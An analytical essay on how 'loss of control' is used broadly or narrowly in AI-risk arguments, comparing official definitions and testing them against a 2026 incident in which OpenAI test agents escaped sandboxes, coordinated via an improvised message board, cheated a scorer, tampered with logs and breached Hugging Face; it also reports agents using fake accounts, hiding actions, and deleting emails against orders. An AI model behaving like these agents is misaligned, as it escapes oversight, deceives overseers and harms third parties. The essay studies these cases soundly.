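# Broad and narrow meanings of "loss of control" in arguments about AI risk

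## What losing control of AI can mean, and how an argument can switch meanings

In writing about AI risk, "loss of control" usually means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Governments, companies and researchers apply the phrase to events of very different severity. It can describe a software agent deleting files that nobody asked it to touch, which an engineer restores the same afternoon, or AI systems permanently escaping everyone's control and leaving humanity marginalised or extinct. Some critics of AI precaution complain that its advocates win agreement about minor incidents and then treat it as agreement about the catastrophe. Some advocates object that skeptics refute the catastrophic scenario and then proceed as if they had also dealt with the minor incidents. Whether either complaint is fair depends on what the phrase meant at each step of a particular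 argument.

One example is the sentence "experts consider loss of control a real risk". Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, made nearly this claim in December 2025, saying that many experts take loss of control seriously and that it "warrants close attention". The House of Lords Library quoted Narayan in a briefing for a January 2026 debate and drew much of its own account from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a consensus assessment in which an appointed group of experts states what the evidence supports.

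The International AI Safety Report series began after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute to the series, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominate its advisory panel. It makes no policy recommendations. The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) present the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as a complement to assessments like the UN panel's, which cover wider concerns such as human rights, fairness and privacy.

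In the broad sense, loss of control is any case in which an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised or can reliably direct, including cases that people soon stop. In this sense, the sentence about experts is close to a truism, because few experts would deny a risk that has already occurred. Bengio and colleagues note that current systems sometimes produce outputs that conflict with what developers or users intended, and recall an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them.

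In the narrow sense, loss of control means AI systems escaping all human control with no clear way to regain it, with takeover or extinction as the extreme. Read this way, the same sentence presents a disputed view as settled. According to Bengio and colleagues, some experts find outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* described three views: that such scenarios were implausible, that they were likely, and that they had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because the stakes were so high. So the sentence should say "some experts", and "a real risk" could mean anything from "not impossible" to "likely".

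A claim that AI could cause a "loss of control" is more modest when the term is used broadly than when it is used narrowly, because many more events fit the broad sense.

Both senses have legitimate uses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the narrow sense because catastrophic events need a different kind of response, with different urgency. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) want to detect misbehaving systems from publicly visible traces, and they treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They note that a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails technically counts, as does a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown while acquiring resources across the world, but that these are different problems and need different responses. Some official definitions are broad and others are narrow. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes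 that much of the literature never explains what being in control means.

### Agents, misalignment, and active and passive loss of control

An AI agent is a system that can act on its own. It makes and carries out plans, uses tools, delegates tasks and keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles. The damage it can do depends on what its operators let it access. Bengio and colleagues observe that a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer service chatbot lacks, such as copying itself onto new machines.

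Misalignment is a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with what developers, users or society intend. It can arise even when no one means harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded both getting the coin and reaching that spot, and the agent had learned the wrong goal.

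In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) distinguish misalignment from loss of control, which are easy to confuse. They argue that a system that robustly pursued its developers' objectives would stay controllable, but that a misaligned one might also stay under control if its safeguards were good enough. Evidence that a model has acquired a bad goal is therefore a reason to worry about control, but it does not show that anyone has lost it.

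The House of Lords Library describes two ways people could lose control of AI. In active loss of control, the AI system works against oversight, for instance by hiding what it does or resisting shutdown. Someone may have designed it to do this, or the behaviour may be an unintended result of misalignment. In passive loss of control, people hand over decisions until they no longer direct what happens, even if the AI never resists them. This may happen because decisions are too fast or complex for anyone to check, because people trust automated answers too much, or because competition pushes organisations to automate more than they can supervise. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that people can lose control even without AI gaining any, if disruption is severe enough.

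Both active and passive loss of control can fit either the dramatic or the mild meaning. An agent that switches off a log has actively worked against oversight, even if people catch it a minute later and resolve the incident within hours. A society that spends decades delegating its finance and administration to systems nobody understands might be unable to regain control, even though every system followed its instructions. Bengio and colleagues restrict their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, and Uuk and colleagues restrict their evidence review to active cases in which the system seeks power, so neither work's conclusions settle how worried to be about the passive kind.

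### Switching senses, and four related moves

Using one term for two such different things is by itself only an inconvenience. People make three complaints about the phrase, and it helps to keep them separate.

A broad term can cover very different cases without leading to bad reasoning, as "vehicle" covers both bicycles and tanks. Narrowing a broad term openly is also fine. Uuk and colleagues, for example, start with a broad definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and then say they will assess only the power-seeking cases.

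A vague term makes borderline cases hard to classify. If a definition requires that regaining control be "extremely costly", for example, somebody has to decide whether a week of outages and a billion dollars is enough. Vagueness does not make an argument invalid, and people can still make arguments about the clear cases.

Equivocation is different, because it happens inside an argument: a speaker supports a claim in one sense of a term and then uses the claim in another. "Switching senses" is a plainer name for it, and it covers honest slips as well as tricks. An invented example:

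- People have already lost control of AI systems many times.
- Losing control of AI systems could end civilisation.
- So something that could end civilisation has already happened many times.

Someone could defend the first premise in the broad sense and the second in the narrow sense. But the conclusion follows only if both premises use the same sense, and in either sense, at least one premise has less support than it seemed to have. Of the three complaints, only this one identifies a fallacy.

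A simple way to expose the switch is to replace the term with its definition. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) did this to a passage where Michel Foucault makes striking claims about truth, replacing "truth" with Foucault's own redefinition, roughly a system of procedures for producing statements. This left only a few mundane remarks about institutions. Doing the same to the example above gives "AI systems have often exceeded their authority" and "AI systems beyond all recovery could end civilisation". Both may be true, but nothing follows from combining them.

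The same paper introduced the motte and bailey, named after a type of medieval castle. The bailey was the pleasant land where people wanted to live, protected only by a ditch. When attacked, they retreated to the motte, a dank stone tower on a mound, and came back down once the attackers gave up. In argument, the bailey is the bold claim a speaker wants to make, and the motte is the modest one that is easy to defend. For example, a speaker might announce that AI will take over the world, claim only that AI agents sometimes disobey when questioned about it, and return to the takeover claim in the next interview. A skeptic could also announce that loss of control is a fantasy, claim only that nobody has shown extinction to be likely when challenged, and later call loss of control a fantasy again.

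People often call any such pattern a fallacy, but Shackel objects to this in a later post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. He explains that a motte and bailey is a doctrine, a body of propositions, while a fallacy is an invalid argument. A speaker can also move between the two positions without changing the meaning of any word. Someone commits a fallacy when they present arguments for the motte as arguments for the bailey.

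In debates about AI, the person who reports a contained incident (one in which a system exceeded its authority and people then stopped it) is often not the person who predicts a takeover. Shackel grants that different things said by different people do not make one fallacy. But he holds that people who declare allegiance to a shared doctrine are still open to criticism if some of them advance the bailey while relying on others to defend the motte. It is debatable how far this criticism applies to AI. People concerned about AI hold only loosely related views, and a researcher who documents misbehaving agents has not thereby endorsed anyone's forecast of extinction. The criticism is fairer against an organisation or a joint statement than against "the AI safety people".

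Skeptics are accused of two other errors, attacking a straw man and attacking a weak man. Attacking a straw man means refuting a position nobody holds, as when a critic says, "They think the chatbots are secretly angry with us, which is absurd." Attacking a weak man means refuting only the weakest position that somebody does hold, as if that settled the matter. For example, a critic finds one blogger who gave a date for the end of the world, shows that the date has passed, and concludes that agents with access to bank accounts need no supervision. A weak man is harder to spot because the quotation is real. The mistake is to treat the failure of one bad argument as a refutation of all the others. A critic can properly refute the most dramatic view when claiming to have refuted only that view.

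In hedge drift, someone makes a carefully qualified claim, and the qualifications gradually disappear as other people repeat it. The qualifications make the claim easier to defend but less exciting. This can happen without any dishonest speaker. Stefan Schubert described it in a post that *Mottes and Baileys in AI discourse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes at length. It differs from the ordinary motte and bailey, in which someone goes back and forth between two positions, because the author keeps to the qualified claim while other people spread the bolder version.

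Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems available up to mid-2025 and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". They stress that this describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. A retelling could easily overstate the finding as "researchers find AI takeover plausible" or understate it as "researchers find AI takeover unlikely".

Schubert suspects that some writers want this to happen, since it spreads the bold version at no risk to themselves. He also sketches an argument that even writers who don't want it come close to intellectual dishonesty if they can foresee the drift and could prevent it fairly easily, but do nothing. That seems too harsh on a scientist whom a headline writer misquotes once. The argument is stronger against people who write documents knowing that politicians and journalists will quote single lines from them.

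### A worked example with invented figures

To illustrate the switch with numbers, suppose a panel of experts puts the chance of at least one event in the broad sense over the next ten years at 70%, and the chance of an event in the narrow sense at 4%. The panel and its figures are made up. A real forecast for the broad event would be close to 100%, since such events already happen, but 70% makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

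AI systems that have escaped all human control are acting outside what anyone can reliably direct, so every narrow event is also a broad event, though most broad events are very different from narrow ones. The 70% therefore includes the 4%. It consists of a 66% chance of a decade in which failures occur but people recover from all of them, and a 4% chance of a decade in which there is at least one they do not recover from. The remaining 30% is the chance of a decade with no failure of either kind.

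An advocate can now say, "Experts put the chance of losing control of AI at 70%, and once we lose control there is no getting it back." The panel did give that figure, but for an event that includes the deleted files, so the listener is left with a probability of permanent loss that is 17.5 times too high.

A skeptic can say, "Experts put the chance of losing control of AI at only 4%, so there is no need to make companies report agents that exceed their permissions." The figure is again genuine, but it is the estimate for an unrecoverable outcome. The reporting rule was meant for agents that exceed their permissions, and the estimate for that is 70%. Clarifying the term does not settle whether a 4% chance of an unrecoverable outcome is tolerable, which depends on stakes and costs.

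The nesting also shows which inferences are safe. If someone proved that broad events never happen, the narrow event would be impossible too. A proof that the narrow event is impossible would leave 66 of the 70 percentage points where they were. In the other direction, a long record of broad events does not establish the narrow one, although it may be evidence about it. How much evidence depends on a third number, the chance of a narrow event given that a broad one occurs:

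P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(narrow given broad)

0.04 = 0.70 × 0.057

By the panel's figures, a person who learned only that some broad event had occurred should raise the chance of the narrow one from 4% to about 5.7%. An advocate who believes that small failures tend to grow into large ones can argue that the 5.7% should be much higher, and a skeptic who trusts people to catch failures early can argue that it should be lower. Both arguments are claims about how AI failures develop, which evidence could support or undermine. An advocate who quotes 70% as the chance of a takeover skips that argument, as does a skeptic who quotes 4% in response to incident reports.

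## How official definitions differ, tried on one incident

The invented panel in the last example had agreed on which two events it was estimating, but real institutions have not agreed on what counts as loss of control. Some define it broadly enough to include an agent wiping a company's database, while others define it so narrowly that probably nothing to date would count.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, gathered many of the existing definitions while looking for one that policymakers could act on. The definitions come from documents with different purposes, including the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a meeting of international experts. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drawn up under the AI Act, requires the companies it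 covers to assess and mitigate loss of control as a systemic risk. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. RAND, an American research organisation, wrote its definition for a report on emergency preparedness. Two more definitions come from the Gladstone Action Plan (2024) and a statement that experts signed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai in 2025.

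The UN's scientific panel added its own definition in September 2026, in a brief about the incident described later in this section. The table gives the key words of each definition. The UN panel's wording comes from its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026), and Stix and colleagues quote the others.

| Document | Key wording | What kind of system | What fails | Recovery | Harm |
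|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control" | General-purpose | Control by anyone | No clear path | Not specified |
| Singapore Consensus (2025) | "outside of human control, with no clear path to regaining control" | Advanced, with AGI as the example | Human control | No clear path | Not specified |
| Gladstone Action Plan (2024) | "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact" | A future system of very high capability | All containment | Apparently none | Not specified |
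| Shanghai statement (2025) | "outside of anyone's control, posing catastrophic and existential risks" | General-purpose | Control by anyone | Not specified | Catastrophic and existential risk |
| RAND (2025) | "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI" | Autonomous and general-purpose | Oversight | Not specified | Potentially catastrophic |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | General-purpose | Ability to direct, modify or shut down | Not specified | Not specified |
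| UN panel (2026) | "humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system" | Autonomous | Ability to direct, constrain or stop | Not specified | Not specified |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (2025) | "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", or any of six alternatives | Any AI system | Compliance with instructions, rules, scope or oversight | Not specified | Only in the last alternative |

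The definitions differ most on whether control can be recovered. The 2025 International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus both use the narrow sense, requiring that there be no clear path back to control. The EU Code, the UN panel's definition and the Senate bill have no such condition, so an event can qualify even if people end it within an hour. Stix and colleagues point out that "no clear path" is vague, because it might or might not include a situation that people could escape only with extreme difficulty and at enormous cost.

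The Safety Report's and the UN panel's definitions fall on opposite sides of this split, but Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel, so the split is not between rival camps of scientists.

Most of the definitions don't specify how capable the system has to be. The Singapore Consensus mentions AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work), but only as an example. The Gladstone plan has the strictest requirement, that the system be able to defeat every attempt at containment. Elsewhere in the literature, Stix and colleagues found researchers who tie loss of control to AI that is more intelligent than humans, and others who tie it to superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine", which rules out very little, because a machine that has got out of control was evidently capable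 enough to do so. But a condition like superintelligence lets anyone who adopts it dismiss every incident involving today's models without looking at what happened.

Some definitions also refer to losing oversight rather than losing control. Oversight means that people can see and check what a system is doing, and control means that they can change it. One can fail without the other. Engineers might watch an agent do damage but be unable to stop it, or nobody might be watching an agent that would stop if told to. RAND's wording combines the two, since under it oversight has failed when it no longer constrains the system. In the Senate bill, subverting oversight is one of seven ways to meet the definition.

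RAND's definition requires consequences that are at least potentially catastrophic, and the Shanghai statement requires catastrophic and existential risks. The EU Code and the UN panel set no minimum level of harm, so under their wording people could lose control of a system that then does nothing bad.

Two more official texts use the term without adding a definition to the table. California's SB 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report, according to Stix and colleagues, so the meaning of the phrase helps determine whether a company must report an incident to the state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), the next edition of the Singapore document, describes AI behaviour that undermines control as already a major problem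 for safety testing, and as "early warnings for loss of control scenarios". Calling present-day misbehaviour an early warning implies that it is not yet loss of control, as the 2025 edition's wording also does.

### Apollo Research's search for a common definition

Stix and colleagues wanted a definition of loss of control they could use, and looked for one first in writing about AI. They found that the existing definitions overlap but differ too much to yield a clear, common one.

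Stix and colleagues then looked for a usable definition in older industries. In cybersecurity, "loss of control" can refer to unauthorised access to personal information. In car safety, it can refer to a rotation that takes the vehicle off the driver's intended path. Within the nuclear sector alone, it can mean a runaway chain reaction, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source. The researchers concluded that none of these definitions transfers well to AI, partly because other sectors have not had to deal with an agent that itself causes the loss of control.

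The nuclear case suggests that an ambiguous phrase can be harmless. Engineers and regulators have apparently used both meanings without trouble, presumably because a rule about storing radioactive sources makes clear which one applies. A minister's speech or a newspaper headline about AI seldom provides that much context.

Stix and colleagues also found a conflict between the two definitions that had been through the widest consultation, those of the EU Code and the International AI Safety Report. In one of their test cases, a coding system wiped an entire production database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything. In another, a model cheated to get a high score on a test. In both cases the user was arguably unable to reliably direct the system, which is enough to meet the EU Code's definition. Neither case meets the Safety Report's definition, because regaining control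 was simple. Stix and colleagues think it implausible that any AI system already on the market would meet the Safety Report's definition, but some may already meet the EU Code's. They do not judge whether either definition is adequate.

They found no shared definition, so they examined detailed descriptions of loss of control instead. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. Most of these works never use the phrase. They kept any scenario that explained how an AI system could bring about an outcome and that fitted the definition in at least one of the EU Code, the Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus or the Senate bill. Of the 40 scenarios that remained, only 12 described the outcome concretely enough to estimate its economic cost.

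Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. Of the other eight, two involve engineered pandemics, two involve the disruption of critical infrastructure such as power grids, and the rest are a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. Stix and colleagues warn that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to put a price on.

Their cost estimates run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Even the least costly concrete scenario in the set is therefore a disaster, although one of the four definitions used to select scenarios, the Senate bill's, would have admitted an agent that exceeds its scope and does almost no damage. This is partly because the researchers chose works about the future of AI, and few authors would write a detailed scenario about a minor incident that only requires restoring files. The researchers also left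 out the gradual disempowerment of humanity, because its outcome is too uncertain. Even so, legislators and the researchers who advise them may talk past each other if the legislators use a definition that includes trivial events while the researchers have catastrophes in mind.

Stix and colleagues worry about two consequences of leaving the term undefined. People may be "crying wolf" when they announce a loss of control and what happened falls short of one, which could teach the public to regard the whole threat as remote and speculative. People may also fail to recognise a real early warning. Both are predictions, and the review offers no evidence that either has happened. The first is notable because it comes from people who take the danger seriously. Stix and colleagues expect the threat to grow and think it very unlikely that society will never face it. To address the problem, they divide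 loss of control into three degrees.

### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account the following month in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, based on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Two of them were staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the third was the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

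The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that were supposed to keep the agents off the public internet. It had switched off some safeguards to see what the models were capable of. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model that it did not intend to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol.

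The agents' unwanted behaviour had started two months earlier. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task, which depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent kept trying, and at one point attempted to break into a shared internal service that supplied software to the agents. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, used that service to leave a note asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes there and wrote their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI noticed.

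In late June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' heavy use caused an outage. OpenAI then found that the agents had compromised the service, took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had used. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, before the managers responsible for incident response understood that the agents had been communicating with one another.

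A day later, agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new way onto the internet. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users left exposed in public data, and posted them for the other agents. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used such credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to get progressively further in.

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, no more than about 6% of the agents used the board, but those that did were well organised. When the agent that created the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its accumulated work to a successor with a larger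 budget, which then assigned jobs to the rest.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full administrative access to at least one machine. They also accessed internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says that they broke into one other outside service, and that none of this affected its own products or customers' data. Scientific American reported at the time that Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or the software it distributes, but was still checking whether the breach had affected partners' or customers' data.

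Hugging Face, the victim, responded to the attack before OpenAI, the company running the agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious internal activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. On 20 July it concluded that its own agents were probably behind the attack, told Hugging Face and began containment, and on 21 July it told the public. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the earlier signals.

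### What the agents seemed to be after

OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test. It says agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might host models, datasets and solutions related to their tasks, and went to get them. The Indian Express' *How 'rogue' AI agents became a 'warning shot' about humans losing control* adds that some of the tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended.

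The outside investigators put more weight on the scoring. Greenblatt (2026), summarising their findings, writes that the agents found a cheat that worked on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort.

The two accounts agree on most of the events, but they describe the agents' goal differently. If the agents were trying to solve the tasks, they were doing what OpenAI had asked by forbidden means, but if they were trying to have cheats accepted, they were pursuing a goal OpenAI had never given them. The UN panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, takes the second view and describes cheating and hiding the evidence as a goal that the developers "had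 not assigned". OpenAI's less technical post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), comes close to this view when it calls the agents' actions misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. On either account, the break-in served the test. That goal is much more limited than the one in most takeover scenarios, but it was enough to lead the agents to break into another company's servers.

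### Whether the breach counts

The breach is obviously a loss of control in the broad sense, but it does not seem to be one in the narrow sense. The official definitions are harder to apply. The verdicts below are interpretations of the published wording, and some of the drafters might disagree with them.

The incident clearly counts as loss of control under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires a system to do only one of seven things. The agents did several. They operated beyond the scope that OpenAI intended, changed technical restrictions without authorisation and tried to interfere with the records of what they had done. According to the investigators, they also pursued a goal that nobody had given them. The last item on the bill's list is a system that "otherwise" behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity. The more natural reading is that the harm condition applies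 only to that item, although "otherwise" could imply that it applies to the earlier ones too.

The bill's list is so broad, however, that a yes is not very informative. Anadolu's *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?* reports that an Australian man asked an AI agent to get him into a crowded Pilates class. The agent reportedly hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's reservation to move him up the waiting list. That agent also operated beyond the scope its user intended, so the bill would count both the Pilates booking and the Hugging Face breach as loss of control.

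The breach apparently does not count under a definition that requires "no clear path to regaining control", because Hugging Face contained the intrusion and OpenAI contained the agents. The path was clear even without hindsight. On 12 July, with the attack under way, nobody in charge at OpenAI knew there was any control to regain, but the agents were test runs on OpenAI's infrastructure and OpenAI could have ended the test. Its staff had considered doing so on 27 June and decided against it. The definitions in the International AI Safety Report and the 2025 Singapore Consensus therefore both seem to exclude the breach. It would still fit the 2026 Safety Report's focus on active loss of control, since the agents tried to conceal what they were doing.

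The Gladstone plan's definition excludes the incident even more clearly, because human efforts to contain the agents succeeded. The Shanghai statement's definition also excludes it, unless one thinks these particular agents posed an existential risk.

The EU Code is the most difficult definition to apply here. "Losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" could mean losing any one of those abilities or losing all three. If losing one is enough, the breach probably counts, since OpenAI was clearly not directing its agents reliably. Stix and colleagues read the Code this way when they suggest that a model cheating on a test might qualify, and the agents did far more than that. If people must have lost all three abilities, the breach probably does not count, because OpenAI shut the activity down once it understood what was happening.

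Whether OpenAI lost control also depends on what counts as an ability. Between 8 and 19 July, OpenAI had the means to stop its agents but did not know it needed to, much as a driver who falls asleep still has working brakes. OpenAI kept control throughout if having the means is enough, but lost it for at least eleven days if control also requires enough awareness to use them.

The best argument for counting the breach as loss of control under the EU Code rests on the word "reliably". On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and closed the routes that the agents had used, but on 8 July agents were on the internet again by another route. It is hard to call an operator's control reliable if its countermeasures last only until testing resumes. But OpenAI had not tried to shut the agents down for good. It had fixed the problems it knew about and chosen to carry on testing.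 Whether the breach counts is therefore arguable, though the case for counting it looks somewhat stronger.

The UN panel's definition resembles the EU Code's and is equally unclear about whether one failure is enough. But it includes the ability to constrain a system, so the breach fits it more easily. The sandbox was there to constrain the agents, and they got out of it more than once. On its page for the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel more cautiously presents the breach as a warning about one possible route to loss of control.

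The incident fits the first half of RAND's definition well, because human oversight failed to adequately constrain autonomous AI. The definition also requires the failure to lead to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences, and the disclosed damage was limited. The word "potentially" could still let the incident qualify. Many developers download software and models from Hugging Face, and agents with that much access might have tampered with them, with consequences well beyond one company. But if an event qualifies because of what might have happened, nearly any serious security breach would qualify. Judged only by what did happen, the incident does not meet RAND's definition.

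Experts who comment on the breach rarely specify a definition. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* reported that Stuart Russell told a conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, citing the agents' takeover of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. In the Anadolu article, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, cautioned against treating every such incident as evidence of rogue AI. He said that the scenario in which AI rapidly becomes so capable that humans can no longer control it had not happened. Both statements could be true, because Russell is describing events that the EU Code might cover, while Thickstun is denying one that would meet the Gladstone plan's definition.

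### Cases that are less complete

The breach is a convenient test because it was large and two separate teams investigated it. Other incidents from 2026 show how much the details affect whether an incident counts as loss of control.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol had misbehaved during its evaluations. Anadolu reports that in the most serious case, Mythos used fake accounts imitating real people to gain access to a service for attempted cyberattacks, then tried to hide what it had done. The Institute said it had not previously seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

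Like the breach, this case counts as loss of control under the Senate bill but apparently not under definitions that require there to be no clear path back. The difference is that it is a weaker case under the EU Code, because the reported facts include nothing like OpenAI's failed attempt in early July to close off the agents' routes. The Institute arguably did not direct the model reliably, but there is less reason to doubt that it could have stopped the model. The deception makes the behaviour more worrying, but of the definitions in the table, only the Senate bill's addresses it specifically, under subverting oversight.

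The Hindustan Times article describes a less serious case that OpenAI disclosed later. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them or sent an email. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Even this might count as loss of control under the Senate bill, because nobody intended the agent to write the scripts. It is doubtful that people lost any ability to control the agent, which the EU Code and the UN panel's definition both require. The case does not meet RAND's definition because it had no consequences.

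## The charge that advocates switch between meanings

Official definitions disagree about events like the Hugging Face breach, so a speaker can truthfully call the breach a loss of control and leave listeners imagining something much worse. A critic could charge advocates of AI precaution with exploiting this. Put as strongly as possible, the charge describes three steps:

1. An AI system exceeds its authority and people stop it. An advocate calls this a loss of control, which is correct in the broad sense.
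2. The audience agrees that people have lost control of AI. They can hardly deny it when the company responsible has published a report on the incident.
3. The advocate uses that agreement to support a claim about AI takeover, or a policy that only the risk of takeover would justify.

In this version of the charge, the audience agreed to one claim and the advocate counts them as agreeing to another. Each statement could be true, and the advocate might sincerely believe all of them. The charge also does not assume that takeover is unlikely. People who expect a takeover have reason to object too, because an audience that notices the switch may stop listening to better arguments.

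The last step is harder to judge when it leads to a policy. A contained incident is reason enough to demand stronger sandboxes or prompt incident reports, but a worldwide halt to AI development would be so disruptive that most people would want evidence of something worse. The Indian Express suggests that companies should improve their security if the agents got out because the barriers were poor, and work on alignment if the agents' goals were badly specified. The argument for a slowdown becomes much stronger only once AI systems start to overcome serious efforts to control them. But if contained incidents became frequent and damaging enough, they might justify slowing down even if takeover were impossible. Someone who cites the breach in favour of a slowdown has therefore not necessarily switched senses.

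### Who takes each step

In a speech reported by Hindustan Times, Stuart Russell spoke of "significant loss of control events", using the broad sense. He also asked how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves", which concerns the narrow sense. Whether he switched meanings depends on how he connected the two. He said that the events had so far happened in cyberspace but could easily happen in financial markets, which extends the broad claim to a new setting but falls well short of takeover.

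A blogger took the second step after the breach, writing in the first heading of *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026) that AIs are "already out of control". Three months earlier, the blogger had agreed with most points of view on AI and expected events to show which was most right. The heading refers to AIs in general, in the present tense, but the breach involved particular agents that OpenAI had since stopped.

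Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took something like the third step in September. The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?* reports that he cited the breach as a major reason to slow AI development. He warned that a swarm of agents with similar misalignment but greater capabilities could do catastrophic damage, and might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months if capabilities kept accelerating without sufficient guardrails. His forecast rests on a stated extra premise, that future agents will be more capable, rather than on a change in what a word means, so critics can dispute the premise directly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI’s Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* draws a calmer conclusion. It calls the summer's incidents a watershed, but also the kind of accident that people should expect and even welcome.

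Neither Russell nor the blogger nor Amodei took all three steps. Russell is not responsible for what the blogger concludes, and Amodei did not need the blogger's agreement.

Both senses can still appear in a single news story. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) opens with the question of whether AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's survival. It later explains that an agent "goes rogue" when it acts beyond the task it was given. The article also reports the International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems are not capable enough to enable a loss of control. This gives a careful reader enough information to distinguish the two senses, but someone skimming the article could easily conclude that AI has already begun to escape human control.

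It is harder to find a single author who takes all the steps. The best candidate may be an opinion piece that Fortune (2026) published in March, which describes three incidents from a three-week period. One agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted a Meta AI safety director's emails in bulk while she repeatedly told it to stop. A Chinese agent diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The piece concludes that "Rogue AI is no longer hypothetical" and then says that experts' long debate about AIs turning against humans "can now be laid to rest". JBizNews' *Rogue AI is already here*, which appears to be a repost of the same piece, adds that the prospect of an AI takeover is growing nearer by the day.

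Shackel's method of replacing a term with its definition works well here. If "rogue" means "acting against instructions", the three incidents show that rogue AI exists, but the experts were hardly debating that. If it means "turning against humans", the incidents, which included deleted emails and a cryptocurrency scheme, do not settle the debate. The piece had just named AIs turning against humans as the scenario, although a generous reader could say that the author meant only to settle whether AI agents would ever disobey.

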